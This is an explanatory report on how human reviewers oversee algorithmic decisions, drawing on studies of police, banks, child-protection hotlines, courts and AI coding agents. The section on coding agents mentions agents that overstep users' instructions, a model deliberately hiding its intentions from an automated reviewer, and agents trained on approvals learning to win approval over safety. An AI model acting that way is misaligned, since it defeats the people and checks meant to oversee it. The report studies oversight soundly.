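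At first the officers acted as what Waardenburg calls messengers. To make the weekly overview, an officer had to select 42 blocks of time for each of four types of crime, or 168 in all, and type whatever appeared on the map into a Word document. This could take a day or two. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and one of them assumed that the managers probably knew what the predictions were based on.

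The managers found the lists of predictions too long to use. One officer, Eva, told a management meeting that she was struggling to interpret the predictions, so she had taken them at face value and listed them all. She was honest about the limits of her knowledge, but this didn't help the managers choose where to send a patrol. The managers asked for priorities and concrete actions, and the data scientists wanted the officers to add context, such as whether local drug users might be behind the burglaries.

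### Interpreters

The officers then tried to learn about both the model and police work. When the data scientists couldn't explain individual predictions, the officers searched the police records for clues. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home to a burgled house can usually report only a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers worked out that the model was probably using the start of that period. If a burglar was equally likely to strike at any time in those ten hours, there was only a 40 per cent chance that he came before noon, but the model would count every such case as a morning burglary.

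An intermediary with local knowledge ought to catch this kind of error. But when the officers suggested another method, the data scientists told them that their own was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars weren't allowed, and a data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area. The officers had no way to get these apparent faults corrected.

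The intermediaries had more success with police work. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what kinds of houses, locks and street lighting the area had. They also learned that managers wanted short advice, preferably with the names of possible suspects. The intermediaries cut the weekly overview from an average of 28 blocks of time to five, and from 56 locations to two. They added details to what remained, such as a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, or people who had committed crimes in the area before.

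Some of their reasons for dropping predictions were questionable because they had little to do with where a burglary was most likely. They deleted burglary predictions for places that had had no burglary the week before, although a prediction is most useful where recent crime doesn't already make the risk obvious. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes another occasion, when two officers had to choose between two familiar hotspots and two new ones. They chose the new ones because patrols would get bored of going to the same places.

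### Curators

In the last role, which Waardenburg calls the curator, the officers replaced the predictions instead of translating them. Their head of department encouraged them to use their own expertise, saying that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". The officers had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for storing, labelling and analysing police reports. It showed past patterns and made no predictions, but the officers could check how it had reached a result. It estimated when crimes happened using a weighted average of the reported time periods.

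The officers now decided for themselves where the problem was and sometimes checked afterwards whether the output from CAS matched. One of them, Wendy, said they no longer referred to it at all. They presented their advice on a single slide, without saying where the advice came from. On a typical slide, they recommended alcohol and drug tests for drivers on weekend nights and listed the locations.

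No one knows whether the officers' advice was better than the model's predictions. The officers used more sources than the model did, and their objection to its burglary times was reasonable. One officer preferred the new tool's times because they were "more explainable", but that doesn't make them more accurate. To compare the advice with the predictions, the police would have had to save both each week and check them against the crimes that followed.

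### Why the algorithm got the credit

Only the intelligence officers knew that they had replaced the predictions. Their head of department said they should keep such choices from the managers, who just needed a clear recommendation. This was easy because the managers checked their phones during the officers' presentations and never really looked at the map, but they usually followed the advice. In an email, managers explained that they had sent a specialised team to an area because of the burglary predictions.

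The intelligence officers' earlier editing had already made it hard to tell the model's output from their own additions. Waardenburg and her co-authors describe slides that combined a prediction with suspects from other databases, so the suspects also appeared to come from the algorithm. At one briefing, an intelligence officer had added a man's name to a prediction of public nuisance. Patrol officers who knew of him objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

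The data scientists had left data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. The intelligence officers added named suspects to its predictions because managers found them more useful that way. Someone who audited only the model would have missed this, and the man on the slide would have struggled to find out who had chosen him.

The system's complexity also discouraged questions. One policeman had heard how many variables it used and concluded that "that machine must really be a monster". Another thought that a neighbourhood officer's advice might reflect a personal agenda, whereas the data would not. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that the intelligence officers' judgement thus strengthened other officers' belief that algorithms were better than human judgement.

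That belief appeared to be confirmed when the station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47 per cent in a year. Its managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg cautions that burglary may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. Even if better-directed patrols did cause the fall, the officers had by then begun to delete and rewrite predictions, so it would be hard to tell how much CAS contributed.

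### Influence that nobody assigned

Someone who doesn't understand a system can still be more than a nominal approver. The intelligence officers understood little of CAS, but they gained power because of it, since nobody else in the station understood it either and they could offer advice that made sense. They went from typing out lists to having 20 minutes at the start of management meetings. Wendy said the managers now treated them as partners.

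The managers kept formal authority while the officers gained much of the real authority, roughly as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the managers were mistaken about whose proposals they were approving. They trusted the proposals because of what they believed about an algorithm, so they had little reason to ask how good the officers' own judgement was.

Measuring the override rate would not have revealed the problem. The managers seldom departed from the officers' slides, and the officers' earlier habit of dropping 54 of 56 locations might have looked like vigorous human oversight.

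Waardenburg recommends regulation and close monitoring to keep translation from turning into substitution. She also warns that unguided access to data can lead intermediaries to trust their own interpretations over the algorithm's output. But the officers found the apparent error in the burglary times by searching the police records, so restricting access would make such errors harder to find. A simpler remedy might be to label each item on the slide as a CAS prediction, the department's analysis or a suspect an officer had added. The managers could still have followed the slide and would have known whom to question about each item.

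### Explaining a decision that staff cannot change

The intelligence officers could quietly replace a prediction because they controlled what reached the managers. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three workplaces where staff had to present an AI system's decision and could not easily overrule it. Each researcher studied one workplace, observing the work and interviewing both the staff and the people they advised.

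| Staff | What they could see | What they told people | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants at a German bank | A page of bullet points after a rejection | Reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold | Nothing about the decision |
| Seed sorters at a plant-breeding company | Images, a graph and the main features of each batch | At first the colour or size of the seeds, later what they had learned from the images | Nothing, because the machine sorted the seeds at once |
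| Recruiters at a consumer goods company | Personality scores and a word cloud | The scores, and later an automatic report | The report, but hardly the selection |

Of the workplaces studied, the bank is the most like a benefits office. Since 2017, its consultants have entered a customer's data and clicked a button to get the decision. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler likewise describe loan consultants who used to manage the whole process but could no longer adapt or overrule the result. They interviewed 60 consultants in 2019, according to the science news service idw. Mayer worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

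The bank's consultants often couldn't understand the system's decisions. One couldn't see why it had rejected someone with an above-average income and no debts, and the only reason listed on the page of reasons was that the customer's finances were unstable. Consultants kept the page out of the customer's sight and gave explanations based on their past experience. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new threshold because the customer wouldn't know.

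In a conversation the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. The customer gave up, still puzzled. He might have spent weeks looking for an entry that didn't exist.

The bank consultants and the police intelligence officers both substituted their own judgement for the system's. The consultants passed on the system's decision but gave customers their own reason for it, and a false reason can lead a customer to fix the wrong problem. The officers made the decision themselves, but their managers assumed it was the system's, which kept anyone from checking the officers' judgement. To find false reasons, an employer would have to listen to the consultants' conversations with customers, because the bank's records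 would show that the consultants had followed the system every time.

Consultants had a personal motive for hiding the system's role, because they feared that customers would see no reason to visit a branch if consultants only typed in their data. Admitting that they didn't know why the system had rejected someone would have confirmed that fear. Hiding the system didn't solve the problem. When Mayer returned to the bank in 2025, a manager worried that customers might see no value in personal advice and go to a digital bank.

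HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes a different arrangement in lending, in which risk analysts review the application and make the final decision themselves when an automated system gives an ambiguous "yellow" signal. These analysts have less need to invent the system's reasons, since they can give their own, which are the actual basis for the decision.

### Learning enough to explain

The seed sorters began much as the loan consultants had. They used to judge seeds by eye and hand, and after AI-controlled machines took over the sorting, they still explained the results by colour or size, even when the model had used something else. But the supply chain managers they advised complained that "colour" didn't tell them enough to decide which country to send each batch to.

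The sorters started to compare the machine's images with how the seeds later grew. They learned, for example, to recognise patterns that might mean some seeds would come up late. They set up weekly meetings with the managers, showed them the images and asked where each batch was going. They still couldn't change the machine's decisions, but they could now say something useful about the seeds.

Mayer and colleagues count this as a success because the sorters regained their authority over the managers, but that is a weaker test than whether the explanations were true. Managers also used the explanations to turn down complaints, sometimes refusing a refund by saying the buyer hadn't looked after the seed. The sorters' small research projects on how images related to results in the field are better evidence that they had learned something real.

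By contrast, senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' expertise, so the recruiters welcomed scores that looked objective. They showed the managers an applicant's scores and word cloud, although one recruiter told the researchers she had "no clue" why the system had picked those traits. When managers asked what a score of 59 meant, recruiters could say it was low but had trouble explaining why.

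The recruiters then spent four months with the developers designing an automatic report. They wrote the description of each score and chose which groups of high- and low-performing employees to compare applicants with. Managers liked the report and used it in interviews, asking applicants to respond to their low scores. One manager defended a doubtful applicant partly because she had the highest AI score. The report looked neutral but again contained the recruiters' choices, although the recruiters left the selection itself to the system. These findings are not evidence that the scores predicted job performance.

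### Reviewers who had the power to disagree

Unlike the loan consultants, radiologists can reject an AI tool's result. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer and breast cancer and to determine bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

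Lebovitz and colleagues studied radiologists in three departments and found that only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked the AI tool's results into their own judgement. These radiologists questioned each result and related it to what they knew, which took considerable effort when they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its answer without much reflection. The study focuses on how doctors reach a diagnosis, so it offers little evidence about what patients heard.

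The comparison is useful because all three groups worked for the same hospital and had the power to make the final diagnosis. Having that power evidently did not ensure that they examined the tool's answers. Opacity by itself did not determine what they did either, since one department found a way to work with a tool that gave no reasons. But the tools and the diagnoses also differed, so it is hard to say how much the radiologists' habits mattered.

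### Deference, substitution and admitting ignorance

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences between the workplaces they studied to whether listeners valued the staff's expertise and whether staff met the same people repeatedly. Staff whose expertise was valued hid the system's output, while recruiters, whose expertise listeners doubted, showed it openly. Staff who met the same people repeatedly improved their explanations, but the loan consultants usually saw a customer once and never learned how bad their explanations had been.

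The first condition seems plausible, but the Dutch police case counts against the second. The intelligence officers met their managers constantly, and over time their advice became less open about its sources. Through regular contact, they learned that the managers wanted brief advice and suspects. The supply chain managers, by contrast, wanted details they could use to ship seeds. More contact may simply make an explanation fit its audience better, and the explanation becomes more truthful only if the audience has a use for accurate information.

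It probably also matters whether a wrong explanation comes to light. Seeds that sprout late lead to complaints, which the sorter has to answer. If a patrol goes to a predicted hotspot and nothing happens, the patrol may have deterred a burglar or the advice may have been wrong. A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid the loan. Police and bank staff could therefore give poor explanations for years without finding out.

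Staff find it easier to defer to the output when it gives them authority they otherwise lack, as it did for the recruiters, or when they don't have time to question it. They can substitute something else only if they trust another source more and nobody compares what they pass on with what they received. The intelligence officers had the police databases and controlled the slide. The loan consultants had no control over the decision, so they could replace only the reasons for it.

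Eva's remark at the management meeting is the clearest admission of ignorance in these studies, and in response she was asked for something more concrete. Other staff were frank with the researchers but less so with the people they advised. One seed sorter said he felt a bit stupid when a manager asked how the model had decided and he wasn't sure. Honesty would presumably be easier if saying "I don't know why" meant that a specialist had to find the answer, and if staff didn't have to seem knowledgeable to keep their jobs, but none of these workplaces met both conditions.

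A benefits office could copy one of the seed company's practices fairly cheaply by sending a claimant's follow-up calls to the caseworker who gave the first explanation. If she had blamed the decision on the claimant's change of address, she would then hear from him that his proof of address had made no difference.

### What a few workplaces can show

Waardenburg's study shows how substitution came about, but not how common it is. Some evidence suggests it went beyond her police station. She attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and towards the end of her fieldwork officers from different stations were stressing the need to replace predictions. She also warns that the Dutch police are hierarchical, with little contact between departments and a culture that prizes brevity and action; managers in another profession might have asked for evidence.

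Long observation is one of the few ways to discover what staff hide from their managers. The managers thought they were following the algorithm and would have said so in a survey. Waardenburg sat next to the officers as they prepared their advice, so she could see that the managers were mistaken.

Mayer and colleagues studied only a bank, a seed company and a recruitment department, so they can't separate the effects of their two conditions from other differences between the three workplaces. They also had no case in which listeners both doubted the staff's expertise and met them only once. A delivery driver who writes to an unknown support agent about a suspended account may well be in that position, and the agent would have little to gain from learning the real reason for the suspension.

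Most of the listeners in these studies were colleagues with some power to push back. The bank's customers were the only listeners the decisions were about, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them. The systems were predictive models that came with a map, a score or a few bullet points. Mayer and colleagues suggest that generative AI could help staff tailor explanations to each client, or let clients interpret the output without staff. A consultant could now get a convincing reason for a rejection from a language model in seconds, but the customer would be no closer to the real reason unless the model had access to how the lending system reached its decision.

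## Operating records: how often reviewers overrule the system

Many deployed systems record whether the reviewer accepted or rejected each output. These records can cover thousands of real decisions, far more than an observer could watch. Override rates vary widely. Polish clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred of a computer's judgements about unemployed people, while call workers at an American child-protection hotline overrode a third of their system's strongest recommendations.

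### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a system that profiled unemployed people and assigned each to a group. Offices considered one of these groups not worth investing in. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the clerk had the final say over the group, but the Ministry of Labour also wanted offices to make more standardised decisions. Clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics.

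Most of the clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The reviewer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is in a similar position, because a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the recommendation. Lack of time and fear of trouble would both have kept the override rate low, whether the profiles were good or bad.

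When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that it will happen again. Her score determines her protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button or a guard at her house. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that officers can raise a score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

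The same number was still in use a decade later. Officials gave it to the New York Times for an investigation that also appeared as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), and it also appears in Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Officers' habits may have hardly changed in those years, or people may have kept repeating one old count. The police have had a new risk assessment protocol since Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), so the number may not describe what officers do now.

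According to an audit summary in the AI Incident Database, officers raise VioGén's scores less often when they feel overworked. Their workload doesn't reduce the danger a woman faces, so at least some of their agreement with VioGén probably comes from lack of time.

The number of scores that officers should have raised is harder to work out. The Star reports that about 14 per cent of women whom VioGén rated as low-risk, and 8 per cent of those it rated as negligible-risk, later reported further harm. Their scores weren't necessarily wrong. If every woman in the low-risk group had a 14 per cent chance of further harm, the system would have rated the group correctly, and 14 in 100 would still have been hurt. The figures also don't show attacks that officers prevented by raising a score, because those women would have had nothing more to report.

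The homicide figures are alarming but similarly hard to interpret. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Judging whether VioGén had failed to distinguish these women from others requires knowing what share of all the women it assessed had such scores.

### When disagreeing takes more work

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making freedom of information requests before it learned how the tool works. The training materials it obtained mention deportations, bail conditions and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme.

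Home Office officials have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

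Even without a target, the extra writing can limit how many recommendations an official rejects. Suppose she has 40 recommendations and two hours, and needs one minute to accept a recommendation and ten to reject one. She can reject at most eight. If 12 are wrong, she has to accept at least four of them or leave part of the queue for tomorrow. Privacy International describes the system's design but doesn't report how often officials accept its recommendations, so we can't tell from its analysis how large this effect is in practice.

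It makes sense to ask officials to explain rejections, because their explanations could help improve the tool. But the person affected by the decision needs an explanation of an acceptance at least as much. A lawyer quoted in a later Privacy International complaint to the regulator says that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. The Home Office could ask for a short reason either way. Reasons for routine acceptances would probably turn into stock phrases, so it might work better to ask for a proper explanation of a small random sample of them.

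### How to read an override rate

A low override rate is equally consistent with reviewers who lack the power to overrule the system and reviewers who have that power but approve outputs without scrutiny. A high rate may come from good judgement or from bad guesses. To distinguish these cases, an office needs to estimate how many outputs were wrong, what information the reviewers could see, and how much extra work it took to disagree.

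Suppose a benefits office gets 2,000 fraud flags a month and its reviewers reject 60, an override rate of 3 per cent. The office first has a separate team investigate 200 randomly chosen flags thoroughly, which includes phoning the claimants. The team finds that 16 were wrong, or 8 per cent, which suggests about 160 wrong flags in the whole month. (A sample of this size leaves a good deal of doubt. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 250.)

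The team then investigates all 60 rejected flags and finds that the reviewers were right to reject 45 and wrong to reject 15. They caught 45 of roughly 160 errors, or 28 per cent, which seems poor.

However, the reviewers may not have had the facts they needed. The team goes back to the 16 wrong flags in its sample and opens each file as the reviewer saw it. In six files, something on the screen pointed to the mistake, but in the other ten, only the phone call revealed it. If the same proportion holds for the month, reviewers could have spotted about 60 of the 160 errors, and they caught 45 of those, so they were fairly careful but had incomplete files. Another training course would help them catch at most 15 more errors, whereas a phone call before each payment stops might catch up to 115 more.

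Finally, the office checks whether reviewers reject fewer flags because rejecting takes more work. Reviewers have to fill in a form to reject a flag but only click a button to accept one. For a month, the office drops the form for a random half of the flags. Reviewers reject 36 flags in that half and 30 in the other, and five of the six additional rejections are correct, so the form had mostly been discouraging correct rejections. If most of the additional rejections had been wrong, the form would mostly have been stopping reviewers from acting on mistaken hunches, and the office might want to keep it.

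With a better model, the same 3 per cent override rate could be too high. If only 10 of the 2,000 flags were wrong, at least 50 of the 60 rejections would be mistakes.

Review times can add to the evidence from override rates, mainly when they are very short. If a file takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves it after five seconds, she can't have read it. Such a record can matter in court, as in the lawsuits over insurers' bulk denials. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she read the file, because it may have been open while she did something else.

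### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Offices rarely collect all this information. Some of it is available for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because a software fault there showed wrong scores to experienced staff handling real cases.

The county's call workers decide whether to send an allegation of abuse or neglect for investigation, which they call screening it in. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. One of its models estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another the chance that somebody will report concerns about the child again. The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against an investigation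 if a supervisor approves.

For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, such as indicators that should have been positive. Most scores that workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. The data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about them.

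| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Workers saw the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Workers saw the label, but the correct score was too low for it | 57% |
| The correct score called for the label, whatever workers saw | 71% |
| The correct score would have called for the label, before the county had the tool | 58% |
| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
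| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | around 30% |

Workers overruled the label in 34 per cent of the cases where they saw it, and in 43 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. They did this even though only overruling required a supervisor's approval. The difference isn't large, and it hardly shows that workers reliably recognised a wrong label.

Workers did much better with scores that were too low. When a score between 11 and 15 should have been higher, they were about twice as likely to ask for an investigation as with other calls in the same range. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, they asked for an investigation about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

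Families whose scores were too high had less protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable tendency to discount inflated scores, except at the top of the scale. Child-protection hotline workers may reasonably worry more about missing an abused child than about an unnecessary visit, but that visit can still frighten a family that did nothing wrong.

The workers could correct for the fault without noticing it. They heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, where the details that the tool had read as zero were still correct. If the tool missed a parent's earlier contact with child welfare services, for example, the worker could find it herself. Based on their analysis and discussions with county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before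 the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. Someone who had always had a score to start from might not do as well.

The tool displayed only a number, without an explanation or its inputs. Listing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that workers might equally have trusted the list and not opened the original records.

All of this measures the workers against the recalculated score, which is only another prediction. Investigations provide some independent evidence that the workers' decisions were sensible, because after each one a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social worker decided that the family did in more than half the cases where the score was too low and in 15 per cent of the others. The county has no such check on the calls that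 workers turned away, so nobody can tell from the data how many children they should have helped and didn't.

The workers did pay some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they sent more calls with very high correct scores for investigation and fewer with low ones. The overall share they sent stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county could handle only so many. The share of investigated families that got services through a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent.

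*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Allegheny County is an exception worth taking seriously because it involved trained staff and real children. But its reviewers were unusually well placed to correct the model's errors, because they had good data where the model had bad data. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where people saw the same facts as the model, their changes made its predictions slightly worse. The call workers would probably find it much harder to correct a model that drew the wrong conclusion from the right data.

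### Judges and risk scores

American judges often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest if released before trial. They can depart from it, and some do so far more often than others, so an average override rate would be a poor guide to any particular judge's behavior. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who review this research, describe a consensus that the wide differences between judges are a large part of why the scores have disappointed. Supporters had expected a sharp and lasting fall in jail populations, but some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller one than hoped.

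Overruling a score can also add bias. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 study by Alex Albright found that the gap in Kentucky bail decisions between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to receive scores, both because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more and because judges overruled scores of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black.

The first reason can widen the gap even if every judge treats the people in her own court alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows 90 per cent of the recommendations to release them. Another county has 10 white and 90 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows 60 per cent. Across both counties, 87 of the 100 white defendants are released, but only 63 of the 100 Black defendants are. Neither judge's record would reveal any discrimination. The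 second reason is more troubling because it means the same score counted for less if the defendant was Black.

Discretion over a risk score doesn't necessarily make disparities worse, and there was no sign that it did in Allegheny County. After the tool arrived, workers investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children than before. Among calls with the highest correct scores, the rate of investigation didn't depend on how poor the neighbourhood was.

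Judges sometimes improve on a faulty recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on sentencing in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but in violent crime cases they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient. Although the Maryland recommendations weren't risk scores, the finding suggests that an error's direction affects whether a judge corrects it.

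It is hard to measure whether judges improve outcomes when they depart from a pretrial score. If a judge releases someone with a high score, the court will find out whether he comes back, but if she jails someone with a low score, nobody can find out whether he would have. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can partly get around this by comparing judges who release the same share of defendants and checking whether those who depart from the score more often have fewer missed court dates.

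Even that comparison assumes the judge was trying to make a better prediction. She may have released a man with a high score because he alone looks after his children. If he then misses a hearing, her decision will look like a mistake in the data, although she may have known the risk and thought it worth taking. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about the call workers, who can trust the score as a measure of risk and still think something else matters more in a particular case.

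### People who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software. A coding agent, for instance, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. It often asks her permission first, so she reviews work she requested herself. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see a problem in this double role, because the person who is supposed to stop the agent also wants it to finish the job. Her mistake may harm other people, such as customers whose records a careless command deletes.

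Developers have begun to publish how often users approve what an AI agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. However, users reject 39 per cent of plans when the agent presents one for the whole task, so they are evidently capable of objecting. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and people probably reject many plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger.

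Anthropic also tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check called auto mode, which blocks actions it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands. Using both would have stopped 943, because the testers caught only six that auto mode had let through.

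Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But people who get through 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

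Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with auto mode, so the design deserves a close look. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. Neither point seems likely to explain a failure rate of 86 per cent.

The planted commands show that an approval rate reveals little about how well users catch dangerous commands. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous and that users catch dangerous ones as rarely as the testers did. Out of 100,000 commands, they would reject 3,000, including only about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones. An ideal reviewer, who rejected only the dangerous commands, would approve 99.9 per cent, compared with the users' 97 per cent.

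OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer that comes close to that rate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives, more than Anthropic's users do. Yet it refused 90 per cent of the actions in a synthetic test of agents that overstep what the user wanted. The products and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that a reviewer can approve almost every request it receives and still refuse most of the actions it should.

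Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without the user's approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed any command starting with "python", which covers practically anything a program can do.

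The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, a share that grew with experience. The same study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving each step, experienced users may watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Interruptions are also overrides, but the approval rate doesn't include them.

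These approvals don't establish that people trust their agents. Repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Refusing also takes more effort than accepting. After a refusal, an agent is designed to look for another way to do the same thing, so the user may soon face a new prompt.

Users often can't tell what they are approving, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

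Better prompts might close part of this information gap. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt could show whether the user could undo the action, and that developers could point out unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used. But developers may be able to show less about why an agent acts. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming harder to inspect.

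Automated checks could reduce the load on the human reviewer. In an illustrative case from OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed the user's approval. An automated reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, which leaves three decisions for the user. Someone with three decisions to make will plausibly read them more carefully than someone with 720, though Trębacz and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that attackers can mislead the automated reviewer, and that it may miss a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

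In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. That advice is sound for someone who will read the changes, but most of Anthropic's testers didn't catch even an obviously dangerous command.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to check whether a reviewer is still examining the actions she approves. An employer could measure whether she spends longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, whether she disagrees less as a session goes on, and whether she asks for more information when the stakes are higher. It could also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give her a break or further training if she misses them. The researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data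 against her. People also adapt to what their employer measures, so a reviewer who must spend at least 30 seconds on each approval can just wait that long before clicking.

A more serious problem arises if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the next version of the agent on them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers would then reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the agent would produce more of them. They present this as a risk but don't measure it. If it happened, a rise in the approval rate from 97 to 99 per cent could mean that the agent had become safer, or only better at getting approval.

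## Inquiries and lawsuits about human review that failed

Operating records seldom show what managers told their reviewers or what a doctor saw before signing. Royal commissions, parliamentary committees and courts can demand emails and question witnesses, but usually do so only after many people have been hurt. Australia's Robodebt and the American insurer Cigna's PxDx both applied simple rules and had little to do with AI, but the people who worked with them were in much the same position as a caseworker who is given a fraud score.

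### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS, the system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, as a $52 million system designed to save money by flagging fraud and taking human review out of the claims process. The system searched the records of employers and claimants for signs of fraud. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, it then sent a questionnaire to a mailbox on the benefits website, which people may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. Next, it sent them a letter charging them with fraud, and they had 30 days to appeal before the system began to collect.

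The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review at all. Most claimants therefore had no intermediary who could see or change anything, even where a short conversation could have cleared up the problem. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, for example, she would report $150 for each, and both weeks would look wrong although the total was right. MiDAS classified this as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

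MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). By the end of 2016, the state had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 per cent error rate comes from these figures, and compares with 44 per cent in cases where a person had taken part.

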